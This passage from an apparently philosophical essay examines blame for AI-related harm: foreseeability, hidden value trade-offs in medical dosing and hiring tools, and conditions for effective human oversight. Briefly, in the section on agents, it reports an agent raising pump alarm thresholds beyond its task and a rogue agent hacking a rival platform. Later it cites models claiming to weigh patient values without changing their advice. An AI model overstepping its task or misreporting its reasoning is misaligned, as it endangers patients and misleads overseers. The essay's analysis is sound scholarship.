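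Miller also argues that foreseeability is not enough for blame. In one example, a boy called Jon throws his little brother's chocolate bar into the neighbour's garden, and the neighbour's dog eats it and dies. The death was foreseeable for Jon because he knows about the dog and knows that chocolate is bad for dogs, but he does not connect the two facts. If he gave the matter as much thought as he should have and still missed the connection, his ignorance was blameless, and most people think that blameless ignorance is an excuse. Miller concludes that philosophers who agree should require actual foresight of at least the general type of harm before blaming someone.

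Miller is right that a foreseeable harm can be nobody's fault, but requiring actual foresight for blame seems an overreaction. It would excuse a doctor who never considered that the software might be wrong. The test for culpable ignorance works better here. Under that test, she is to blame for a harm she did not foresee only if she could have foreseen it and was at fault for missing it.

### Conditions and uses that nobody tested

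The figure of 20 injuries, like any track record, holds only for patients like those in the tests. If a hospital tests the system only on adults and then uses it on children, it cannot estimate how many children will be harmed, but it can know that it has no estimate. The hospital is taking a risk even though it cannot say how large the risk is, like someone who drives a lorry over a bridge without knowing how much weight the bridge can bear.

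The nature of the errors can also be hard to anticipate. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) discusses "strange errors", which result from features of the input that people overlook or consider irrelevant, and which would strike people as wildly wrong if they knew the truth. In one example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. In medicine, a system might diagnose meningitis in someone who has a brain tumour. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody can anticipate the nature or size of such errors, and that further inquiry would not help while there is no general theory of them. An error rate does not solve this problem because it gives only the frequency of errors.

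Strange errors do not excuse everyone. Many errors are not strange, and careful testing can reveal their patterns. Anyone who knows that strange errors occur can also allow for that uncertainty. For dosing, this means checking whether the dose is plausible, which works even if nobody understands what caused the error. A wrong diagnosis may be much harder to catch, because a mistaken diagnosis of meningitis seems plausible until someone finds the tumour.

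People also use AI systems in ways the developer did not intend. Trusilo and Danks mention that the company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant running on an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war. They argue that developers of civilian AI can reasonably foresee military uses and so bear some initial responsibility for them, which developers can reduce by testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring use. Nobody blames hammer manufacturers for murders, but Trusilo and Danks consider AI different because it can enhance almost any other technology, which makes military use both more likely and more consequential. Their case is stronger for specific uses that a developer can test for, such as picking out targets in drone footage, than for military use in general, which is too broad a prediction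 for a developer to act on.

### New abilities and many small actions

AI agents make prediction harder because they choose their own methods. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that the user sets the goal, while the agent works out the means and can bring in other tools and agents. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to reduce the number of false alarms from its infusion pumps. An update then gives the agent access to the pump settings, and the agent raises the alarm thresholds. The hospital's staff may not have imagined this, but they could have foreseen that an agent with wider access might do more damage, and they could have withheld the access until someone had tested the new version. Reed and colleagues cite a newspaper report from July 2026 about a rogue agent that hacked a rival platform by itself. Such reports make it hard to claim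 that nobody could expect an agent to overstep its task.

Mukherjee and Chang, in *Operational Agency* (2026), propose using a system's abilities as evidence of what its developer could have foreseen. They argue that a developer cannot credibly call an outcome unforeseeable if the system could have predicted it. This seems fair to developers, who can examine what their systems predict and decide what to show the user. Applying the same test to the doctor would be unfair, because the dosing system might have calculated a high risk of nerve damage but shown her only the dose.

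Some harms arise only from the combined effect of many harmless actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. It turns down meetings that look unimportant, and over time this cuts a student off from supervision. Each refusal might look sensible to anyone who checked it, and by the time the pattern is visible, the student has already been harmed.

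Baum and colleagues distinguish between a chance to respond to a danger as it arises and an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. The head of the group had only the earlier chance. She knew she had a duty to supervise her students, so she could have told the agent to treat their requests differently and reviewed a week's refusals as a set. Their test is whether her instructions and reviews were good enough for her role, not whether she could have foreseen a particular refusal.

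This works well because neglecting a student is a familiar failing, with or without an agent. It works less well when the harm comes from interactions between agents that belong to different people, a case Baum and colleagues leave aside. If agents at a hundred hospitals each order slightly more of a scarce drug, they may cause a shortage that no single hospital had reason to expect.

### The duty to anticipate

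Much of what can go wrong with AI systems is already known. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, Alexandra Frye borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which is what people know they do not know, and opaque ignorance, which is what they cannot yet imagine. Companies know that AI systems do worse when conditions differ from their training data, that the data carry old biases, that chatbots confidently make things up, and that people behave differently when they work with automation. Frye argues that this knowledge gives companies a duty to anticipate such failures, monitor for them and respond. If a harm really was unforeseeable, a company should be judged more leniently, but it must still put things right and compensate people fairly.

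Someone who exposes others to a known kind of danger must take reasonable steps to find out how serious it is. Suppose the hospital had never measured the system's error rate. A pharmacist could have recalculated 500 past recommendations. If 1% of the system's recommendations were dangerous, she would have expected to find about five, and the chance of finding none would have been below 1%. A hospital that skipped this check cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. This duty is much weaker for an individual doctor, who has neither the data nor the time to do the check.

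The relevant knowledge is also spread across several organisations. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may never hear about the limitations. Together, they can then foresee a harm that neither could foresee alone. The duty to anticipate harm therefore has to include sharing what one knows and asking for what one lacks. Matthias accepted part of this, conceding in a footnote that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers properly about the dangers.

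Each published failure makes similar failures easier to foresee. The first lawyers to file court papers with citations that a chatbot had invented could say with some plausibility that they had not known this was possible. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such inventions can follow from how the systems work and what users enter, so they are a foreseeable engineering risk. An AI agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, so it is hard to say that the user could have foreseen any one of them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that this will change as the dangers become common knowledge.

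A published warning does not by itself show that a doctor could have foreseen the harm. She cannot read every incident report, so the warning must have reached people in her position in a form they could use. A warning about last year's version of the system may also be out of date. And she has to be judged by what was available when she made the decision, which is difficult once the accident has made the danger look obvious.

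### When the risk was worth taking

People who foresee a harm are still not always to blame for it, because they sometimes have good reason to take the risk. Suppose that before the hospital bought the dosing system, its doctors gave 50 dangerous doses for every 10,000 prescriptions, and that with the system the number falls to 20. The hospital could predict those 20 dangerous doses quite accurately, but going back to the old method would have been wrong, so nobody is to blame merely for introducing the system.

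*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the result and may, but need not, be punished if it goes wrong. This is plausible for a driver who has frequent seizures, but much less so for one who has had none for ten years and whose doctor has cleared him to drive. Both can foresee a seizure, but only the first is taking an unreasonable chance with other people's lives.

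In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that sometimes no one is to blame for harm caused by such machines, and that the important question is whether the level of risk is morally acceptable. Writing about military robots, Simpson and Müller use a "tolerance level" for engineered systems to explain who is to blame for malfunctions. If the risk was acceptable, the hospital has a justification, like Duff's driver who hit a parked car to avoid a child. A doctor who missed an error she could not have been expected to spot has only an excuse.

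A risk can be unacceptable even if it is lower than under the old method. Suppose a pharmacist could catch half of the remaining errors by spending three minutes on each recommendation. This would take 500 hours a year, well under one full-time job, and prevent ten injuries. A hospital's refusal to pay for it would be hard to defend, even though the hospital had already reduced injuries from 50 to 20.

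It also matters who bears the risk. If almost all of the 20 patients have poor kidney function and the old method was safer for them, the hospital has helped most patients while putting a few at greater risk. The harms also differ in kind. A lower dose would spare some patients nerve damage but leave others with a cancer that comes back, and nobody can tell from an error rate which of these risks a patient should prefer.

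## Whose values the decision expresses

A dose can injure a patient without being an error. Suppose that in the chemotherapy case the dosing system predicted every risk correctly and recommended the dose its developer intended for such a patient. The man still suffers lasting nerve damage, because the developer gave tumour control far more weight than avoiding side effects. The doctor would have struck a different balance, but the screen showed her only a dose, and she signed the prescription. Attributability is in doubt because the prescription expressed the developer's value judgement rather than hers.

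People who worry about whose values a decision expresses often ask for "value alignment", which can mean two different things. It can mean that the values built into a system match those its user would endorse. A dosing system that recommends doses causing more nerve damage than the doctor would accept is misaligned with her in this sense. It can also mean that the user's values match what she owes the people her decision affects. A doctor who cares only about survival might agree completely with the dosing system and still wrong a patient who would rather keep the feeling in his hands.

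Either kind of agreement can exist without the other. A prejudiced recruiter may use a fair hiring tool, which is misaligned with him but treats applicants better than he would. Engineers often have a third kind in mind, between a system and its developer's intentions. Benhammou (2025), in *Beyond the prompt*, cites LaCroix and Bengio's point that a system can match its creators' intentions perfectly and still be bad for its users.

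### Susan and her ranking tool

Zeiser is concerned with how well a tool fits its user. His example is Susan, a recruiter who can offer a job to only one of many applicants. If she read the applications herself, she would aim for diversity and a gender balance but sometimes put team spirit or specialist skills first. She would look for a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics. These judgements would make the choice hers. But she is short of time, so she uses a tool that ranks the applicants and recommends the promising ones. She understands broadly how it works, but she cannot easily find out or change how it weighs work experience against education and other skills, or how an applicant's declared commitment to diversity affects the ranking.

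Zeiser calls the result an attributability gap, which arises when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the decision and that the user has not endorsed as her own. If the ranking favours long, unbroken careers and Susan never considered whether they matter, her choice reveals little about her judgement as a recruiter, even if the tool has every fact about the applicants right and the person she hires does the job well.

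Even if the tool happens to weigh everything as Susan would, Zeiser thinks the decision expresses her agency only if she had some insight into what the tool rewards. One argument for his view is that if an update had doubled the weight on education, Susan would just as readily have hired whichever candidate the tool then ranked first. Her values therefore did not help bring about the decision, even though they matched it.

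That seems right, although the insight need not cover every weight. Suppose someone lets her sister choose her books because the choices have suited her for years. She has not left the matter to chance, since she would stop if her sister's taste changed. Susan could do something similar by ranking fifty old applications herself, comparing her ranking with the tool's, and repeating this after each update. Zeiser would still want her to be able to defend each choice with reasons. But that is a requirement of answerability, and a choice could be largely hers even if she failed to meet it.

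### How a recommendation weighs survival against nerve damage

Any recommendation presupposes an aim, a view of which means are acceptable and a way of weighing side effects. Zeiser notes that in medicine the aim is often uncontroversial, though not at the end of life, and that side effects leave more room for disagreement. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, recommend an old distinction from medical decision analysis between probabilities, which are the chances of each outcome, and utilities, which measure how good or bad the outcomes are for someone. Suppose the dosing system compares two doses for patients like the man in the chemotherapy case:

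| Outcome | Full dose | Reduced dose |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer returns | 25% | 30% |
| Lasting nerve damage | 30% | 10% |

Among 100 such patients, the full dose prevents 5 recurrences and causes 20 extra cases of nerve damage, or four for each recurrence prevented. To make a recommendation from these figures, someone has to decide how many cases of nerve damage are worth accepting to prevent one recurrence. The developer set the limit at ten, so the system recommends the full dose. The doctor would have set it at three and prescribed the reduced dose. Assuming the full dose harms everyone the reduced dose would harm, the man would then have had about a two in three chance of avoiding his injury. His own limit might be one if he plays the violin for a living, or twenty if he has small children.

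A system can have such a limit even if nobody typed one in. Zeiser describes a program for breast cancer that predicts what other doctors would prescribe, so that its predictions can serve as recommendations. If those doctors tended to treat aggressively, so will anyone who follows the program, even though there is no number to look up. Language models get their leanings from training texts and from the people who write and rate sample answers. Yu and colleagues mention that an early model, InstructGPT, learned from only about 40 contractors. Yu's team also gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone, and got different advice when they told it to answer as his doctor, his insurer or his parents.

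*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured these leanings with 50 clinical dilemmas. Each offered two medically reasonable options, and choosing either meant giving up something, such as the patient's autonomy or protection from harm. The researchers posed every dilemma ten times to each of 12 language models and once to each of 25 physicians. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The physicians were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Most of the models' priorities nevertheless fell within the range found among the physicians.

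The models' consistency becomes a problem when many physicians use the same model. It is not a fault in itself, since one physician asked ten times would probably repeat herself too. But if a hundred physicians would have split 55 to 45 on a decision and all follow the model's advice, their patients all get the same answer, and nothing in the advice shows that the profession is divided.

Doctors also weigh survival against side effects without telling anyone how they do it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI is an opportunity to make such values explicit, because nobody can judge a system's performance without first saying what counts as good performance. Someone can at least find and dispute the developer's limit of ten, while the doctor might never have put her limit of three into words.

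### Three remedies

Zeiser proposes three ways to keep decisions attributable to the people who make them. They can endorse the tool's values, adjust them, or use tools that leave the value judgements to the user.

A user has to be able to see a tool's values to endorse them. The dosing system could print the limit of ten beside the dose. Susan would need a general account of what her tool rewards and some indication of how it applied to each candidate. Common explanation methods provide only part of this information. A heat map may show which part of an image influenced an output, but not whether that part should have counted. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal for labels that would reveal the priorities in medical AI, such as saving costs, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. But a label is of little use to a doctor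 who rejects the priorities it lists and has no other tool.

Customisation would let her change the limit. Zeiser draws on a classification by Michal Gal, in which some tools carry out choices that users have stated, some let users choose from a menu, and others use data about users to predict what they want. Zeiser prefers that users state or select their values, because the more a tool predicts, the harder it is for the user to know what she would be endorsing.

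Telling a language model what a patient values may not change its advice as much as one would hope. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two patient cases, one from oncology and one from cardiology. With no preferences stated, GPT-5.2's advice averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, while advice from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Basu then added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their scores moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

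This is weak evidence because the study covered only two cases, the models scored their own advice, and newer models have since replaced them. A small change may also be correct, since already cautious advice has little room to become more cautious. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a model's claim to have considered the patient's wishes as proof that those wishes affected its advice.

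Some wishes are also hard to turn into settings. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. A system that maximises quality-adjusted life-years, which combine length and quality of life, recommends palliative care. Months before the birth are worth much more to Alice than months after it, and a general setting for "longer life" would not capture this. A developer could add a field for important dates, but could not anticipate everything that might matter to a patient.

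### Descriptions that contain value judgements

The remaining remedy is for the tool to supply facts and the user to decide what to do about them. If a system classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient can still remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Zeiser accepts that this helps but argues that descriptions contain value judgements too.

The developer of a system that only labels patients as "high risk" for nerve damage has to choose a cut-off, and a sensible one depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient who will be harmed than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is *m* times as bad as a false alarm and the patient's probability of nerve damage is *p*, the expected harm is *p* × *m* without the label and 1 − *p* with it. Applying the label is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/(*m* + 1). The cut-off is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false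 alarm, and 50% if they are equally bad. The man, whose risk from the full dose is 30%, would be labelled "high risk" by a system with the first cut-off but not by one with the second, even if both systems made the same prediction.

It would help to show the doctor the 30% itself, but someone still had to decide what counts as lasting nerve damage. The definition might include numb fingertips after six months, or only damage that stops a person from buttoning a shirt. Yu and colleagues show that even a simple equation involves such choices. Doctors adjust the doses of many drugs using the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a standard estimate of kidney function. Until 2021, guidelines recommended a different calculation for Black patients, meant to make the estimate more accurate. Major hospitals began to challenge this in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants.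 A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy and equity. A doctor who uses the estimate relies on that compromise, whether or not she knows about it.

The threshold for acting on a prediction needs its own justification, however accurate the prediction is. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive health, describes a trial in which a blood marker revealed a possible relapse early, but starting chemotherapy earlier in response did not improve overall survival. The article also recommends recording when clinicians override a system, since a pattern of overrides may reveal patient preferences that the system leaves out.

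Nobody can examine every value judgement behind the information they use. Zeiser points out that people also take such judgements on trust when they rely on scientific studies or what others tell them. He therefore suggests that attributability comes in degrees. For the doctor, the judgements that could change the dose matter most. If she knows the limit of ten and has thought about it, the prescription can be substantially hers even if she has never considered how the researchers defined nerve damage.

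### Owning a decision and being to blame for it

Suppose the limit of ten was on the first page of the system's manual and the doctor never opened it. The trade-off was not hers, and she would have rejected it, but she is still to blame for prescribing a toxic drug without finding out what the recommendation was meant to achieve. Alignment between tool and user therefore seems necessary for owning a decision but not for being accountable for it. Alignment does affect what she is to blame for, which here is carelessness about what she signed rather than too little concern for the man's nerves.

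Her choice to rely on the system does not make the trade-off hers, because it does not show that she thinks preventing one recurrence is worth ten cases of nerve damage. Her reliance is still attributable to her, and perhaps her laziness is too, since Zeiser himself says that the care a person takes in gathering and checking facts reveals a lot about them.

Another difficulty is that people in official roles often rightly apply values they do not share. A judge may have to impose a minimum sentence that she would have voted against. If owning a decision required personal agreement, the sentence would not be hers, and she could make it hers only by ignoring the law. Even Susan judges on her company's behalf. It seems better to require that the user know which values she is applying and accept that her role entitles her to apply them. A judge can meet this requirement when she applies a statute,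 because she can read it, knows who passed it and can explain in court why it applies, but not when she relies on a risk score whose weights the vendor keeps secret.

Role also matters for customisation, because matching a tool to its user's values is an improvement only if she may properly act on those values. Adjusting the dosing system to the doctor's limit of three would make the decision more hers, but the patient's nerves are the ones at risk. Likewise, a hiring tool that a prejudiced recruiter could adjust to his own taste would make the resulting discrimination fully his own.

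Muralidharan and colleagues argue that medical decisions should fit the patient's values and that the patient should be able to see why they do. In one of their cases, a doctor effectively tells a patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years and knows what she cares about. He is right, and she has good reason to believe him. Muralidharan and colleagues still object because he has taken over a decision about her body. This extends Zeiser's point about accidental agreement to the person affected. The doctor knows that the treatment fits the patient's values, so the agreement is not accidental, but she has had no part in it. Some patients would gladly leave such a choice to a doctor they trust, and that seems unobjectionable if they were offered a say.

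Explanations may not be enough to restore people's ownership of their decisions when the reasons leave several options open. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses choices in which neither option is better but the two are not exactly equal, such as the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another and cites the patient's age. The doctor learns that age favoured this patient, but other factors favoured the other, and she still does not know why age prevailed. Since the recommendation is reasonable, she has little reason to contest it. Kozlovski fears that people will gradually lose ownership of their decisions in this way.

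The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people make commitments through such choices and so shape who they are. If she is right, a tool that breaks the tie without telling the doctor takes away the part of the decision that would have been most the doctor's own. The tool could instead show that both patients have a good claim. But if such cases are common, a tool that often left ties unbroken would be much less useful, and a hospital might want a public rule, rather than each doctor's personal commitments, to break them.

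### When hidden values excuse the user

Herbert, whose hiring system was secretly biased against Black women, has a good excuse for rejecting April. Kozlovski thinks it would be very unfair to call him racist for this decision, since it was not based on any value commitment of his.

He is excused mainly because he could not have known about the bias. If he had learned of it and kept using the system to save time, he might still have deplored the system's values, but he would have chosen to let them determine the outcome of April's application, and his disapproval would not have helped her. He might still be excused if his employer forced him to use the system. Benhammou reports Loi and Spielkamp's concern about people who are required to use automated systems whose goals conflict with their own. These people are excused because they lack control, and their excuse is weaker if they could have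 objected or warned someone.

A user with bad values can hardly blame a tool with the same values for misleading him. Suppose Herbert did want to keep Black women out of the company. If he chose the system because of its bias, he used it to discriminate, and it excuses him no more than a prejudiced assistant would. If he suspected the bias and deliberately avoided checking, he is to blame for his ignorance.

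The case is harder when Herbert is prejudiced but does not know that the system is too. Robin Zheng, whose work on implicit bias Zeiser draws on, distinguishes people who would endorse a bias if they knew of it from people who would not, and thinks that biased behaviour is clearly attributable to the first group. April's rejection is attributable to Herbert by that test, but not by Zeiser's, because Herbert and the system agree only by accident.

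Zeiser's test gives the better answer for this decision. Herbert's prejudice did not affect it, and he would have hired April if the system had recommended her. He deserves criticism for his prejudice, but he would deserve it just as much if he had never rejected anyone. The company has two problems to fix, because replacing the system would still leave it with a prejudiced manager.

### Decisions that a person should own

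So far, owning a decision has looked like something good that people may sometimes trade for speed or accuracy. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that for some decisions it is a duty. Where someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life and liberty, leaving the decision to an AI system can be an injustice even if human experts agree that the system decided correctly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

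1. Every person is entitled to what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people owe one another simply as moral agents.
2. When a decision may change someone's life, this respect requires a decision-maker who appreciates what it means for that person and takes it on as her own. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
3. AI systems can pursue goals, but they have no self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability, so they cannot bear this weight.
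4. Leaving such a decision to an AI system therefore denies the person something owed to her, whatever the outcome.

The duty is strongest for people such as doctors and judges, who already have obligations to the person concerned. Susienka adds that handing over these decisions also harms the people who do so, because they stop using their own judgement and stop feeling responsible for their society.

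Susienka doubts that having a human sign off on the system's decisions is enough, because people under pressure to be efficient will rarely override the system and may end up blamed for decisions they hardly made.

The most serious objection is that human decisions may be less accurate. Suppose parole boards wrongly refuse release to 8 of every 100 prisoners and an AI system would wrongly refuse only 5. Insisting on human decisions would then wrongly keep three more of every 100 prisoners in prison, and it would be strange to tell them that this was out of respect. Human decision-makers also do not always bear the weight of their decisions. A judge with forty cases to hear in a morning may give a defendant very little recognition.

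Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. These concessions are more consistent with a right to a human decision that the person affected can waive than with a general ban. They don't settle what to do when a prisoner insists on a human decision that is more likely to be wrong, but he has at least chosen that risk.

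Her objection that AI systems judge people by statistics about others is less convincing, since oncologists do the same whenever they rely on a clinical trial. Her argument is strongest against decisions that nobody really makes. It allows a doctor to consult the dosing system, provided the doctor considers what nerve damage would mean for this man, makes the choice with him and stands by it. That takes longer than accepting a dose, and doctors can't do it if their hospital allows them a minute per patient.

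## Whether the human could have changed the outcome

A doctor with one minute per patient may know that an AI dosing system makes mistakes, expect some of them to be dangerous and disagree with the priorities built into it, and still be unable to stop an overdose. Hospitals, companies and governments still often present a person in her position as the safeguard. Her task, called human oversight, is to watch an AI system in use and prevent or correct its errors. Whether it is fair to blame her when an error gets through depends largely on what she could have done about it.

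### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person needs four things to achieve it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

A person has causal power if she can do something that would make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The doctor in the chemotherapy case lacks it if she can type in a lower dose but the pharmacy's software takes the dose straight from the dosing system, so her change has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of choice a "pseudo-option", and a broken stop button is one of their examples. An unattractive option is still a real one. If the override works but requires a long form and a call to a senior colleague, the doctor has causal power, although the hospital has made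 it harder to use.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the danger and which action would avert it. The doctor lacks it if the system misreads one laboratory's units and she has neither the patient's original results nor any other way to check the dose. She needs only enough knowledge to correct the dose, not perfect knowledge.

Self-control means she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Boredom or severe lack of sleep can take this away. Sterz and colleagues mention a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The doctor might lose self-control at the end of a 24-hour shift, when she looks at the dose twice without taking it in.

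She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent harm and gives other interests no more weight than they are due. A doctor paid by the developer to run the hospital's trial of the system might avoid overriding it, because every override makes the product look worse. Conflicts can also arise without money. A manager who has to make hiring fair and invite only the best candidates may find that the two tasks conflict.

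Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer, on their account, is a responsible person who also has fitting intentions. The doctor paid by the developer is therefore fully responsible for an overdose that she chose not to question, even though her oversight was ineffective. The doctor whose changes never reach the pharmacy is not responsible for failing to stop the overdose, however conscientious she is.

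This formula works better for deciding whom to appoint than whom to blame afterwards. A doctor who comes to work drunk has no self-control when the wrong dose appears, so by the formula she is not responsible for missing it. But she is still to blame because she was in control when she started drinking, just as a doctor who skipped training is to blame for the ignorance that results.

Some kinds of responsibility do not require the power to change the outcome. Suppose a doctor signs a prescription without looking at it, unaware that the pharmacy's software would have ignored any change she made. She could not have saved the patient, so it would be unfair to blame her for failing to. People can still ask her why she signed and criticise her for carelessness, because she would have signed just as readily if her signature had decided the dose.

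A hospital can undermine several of the conditions at once by giving its staff too little time. If recalculating a dose takes three minutes and the doctor has one minute per patient, she can check at most one patient in three. Selecting the cases that most need a person would help. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead alone, and if it has several, a person picks from them. For certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. The method would not catch every error, though, since a system that misreads the units might return a single wrong dose.

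### Why people stop checking

Even people with enough time tend to check a reliable system less and less. Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying on a system's output instead of looking for information oneself, and it becomes more likely the better the system works. Suppose a doctor signs 200 recommendations a year, of which 1% are dangerous. If she spent three minutes checking each one, she would need ten hours a year and could expect to find about two errors. Ten hours is little time to spend sparing two patients an overdose, but each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing. This can lead to a habit that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call "learned carelessness".

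A hospital can also discourage overrides without meaning to. If the doctor has to write a report whenever she overrides the system but not when she accepts its advice, she may accept a dose she doubts.

Sterz and colleagues report that the experimental evidence is mixed. In some studies, people missed errors because they relied too much on automated systems, or overrode correct outputs because they were too confident in their own judgement. In others, human operators caught the machine's mistakes. The order in which people see information also matters. A judge who sees a high risk score before deciding will tend to notice whatever in the case supports it. Making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to partly counter this, although they then like the system less. Much of this research is several years old, and over-reliance is probably a bigger problem now because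 current systems make fewer mistakes and justify their answers more fluently.

Some people start out trying to check all of an AI's work rather than over-relying on it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, to oversee a language model that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything anyway, but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the model tended to make or focus on borderline cases. A workshop this short cannot show how people behave after six months in the job. But people who find full checking frustrating in the first 20 minutes are unlikely to keep it up, so telling a doctor which patients the dosing system handles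 badly is probably more useful than telling her to check every dose.

Since learned carelessness is well known, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch errors should expect some of them to stop checking. It could, for example, occasionally insert a wrong dose in a training exercise and see who notices. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors made people better at spotting them later. A doctor who has had such training and still signs without checking has much less excuse.

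### Blame for the person nearest the system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they have little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe is a legal version of the same problem.

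*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical car that could easily put its driver in this position. The car can complete whole trips by itself, and the manufacturer emphasises this in its advertising. The driver may take her hands off the wheel, but she must stay alert at all times and take over when an alarm sounds. The car cannot check whether she is alert. If it crashes, everyone can point out that supervising it was her job. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should be proportional to her ability and authority to control the system. The manufacturer would then have to make it realistic for the driver to take over, or accept more responsibility itself.

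A doctor who had ten minutes, a working override and a specific warning about patients with poor kidney function may deserve the blame for missing an error, in which case the doctor is not a moral crumple zone. It helps to ask whether a careful person in the same job would have caught the error. In the hospital where staff catch 80% of dangerous recommendations, one in five gets through even if all the doctors are equally careful, so a single miss is weak evidence that a particular doctor was careless. If the 20 overdoses that get through each year are spread across the whole staff, the fault is more likely to lie in how the hospital has organised the work.

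How much choice the overseer has also matters. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos in which the drone got into difficulties, for example because of bad weather, and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one available and greyed out any others. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure before answering questions about responsibility.

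Participants with one option were faster and more accurate than the others. They also felt less responsible, felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. Although participants with one option felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the developer more responsible.

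The study measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but people who had several options felt more responsible afterwards than people who had one, presumably because they thought a better choice would have saved the drone. A hospital could make its doctors feel more responsible in the same way by adding a second button that does nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such pseudo-choices.

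We can infer little about real systems from the gain in accuracy. The simulated AI system never removed the right answer in the first nine videos, so participants with one option only had to accept it. A real dosing system that allowed only one dose would sometimes allow only the wrong one, and a doctor who could only accept it would add nothing. The participants were also not experts and had nothing at stake. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants human oversight to provide both safety and responsibility, because accuracy improved only in the group with no meaningful choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required in such cases.

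### Meaningful human control

The doctor's power when she signs is only part of the control people have over a dosing system. Others decided how to build it, where to use it and what happens to a prescription after she signs. Meaningful human control is a standard for this whole arrangement of software, people and rules. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven used Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control to turn it into a philosophical theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

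Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. One can test whether the dose in the chemotherapy case tracks a reason by asking whether a different reason would have led to a different dose. Software with no place to record that a patient plays the violin for a living will recommend the same dose whether he does or not. The doctor and the software together can still track that reason if the doctor asks the patient what matters to him and adjusts the dose, but not if she accepts whatever the software recommends.

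Tracing means that at least one person who designs or works with the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. Kozlovski illustrates this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Naming the test driver as the responsible person would satisfy the condition only if the driver also had suitable training and the system made it technically feasible to act on that responsibility.

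Tracing requires only one such person, who might be an engineer at the developer. A dosing system could therefore be under meaningful human control even though this doctor had no way to change the dose, so the fact that the system meets the standard is not enough to make her blameworthy. The standard is more useful for judging whether the people who set up the arrangement left anyone in a position to take responsibility.

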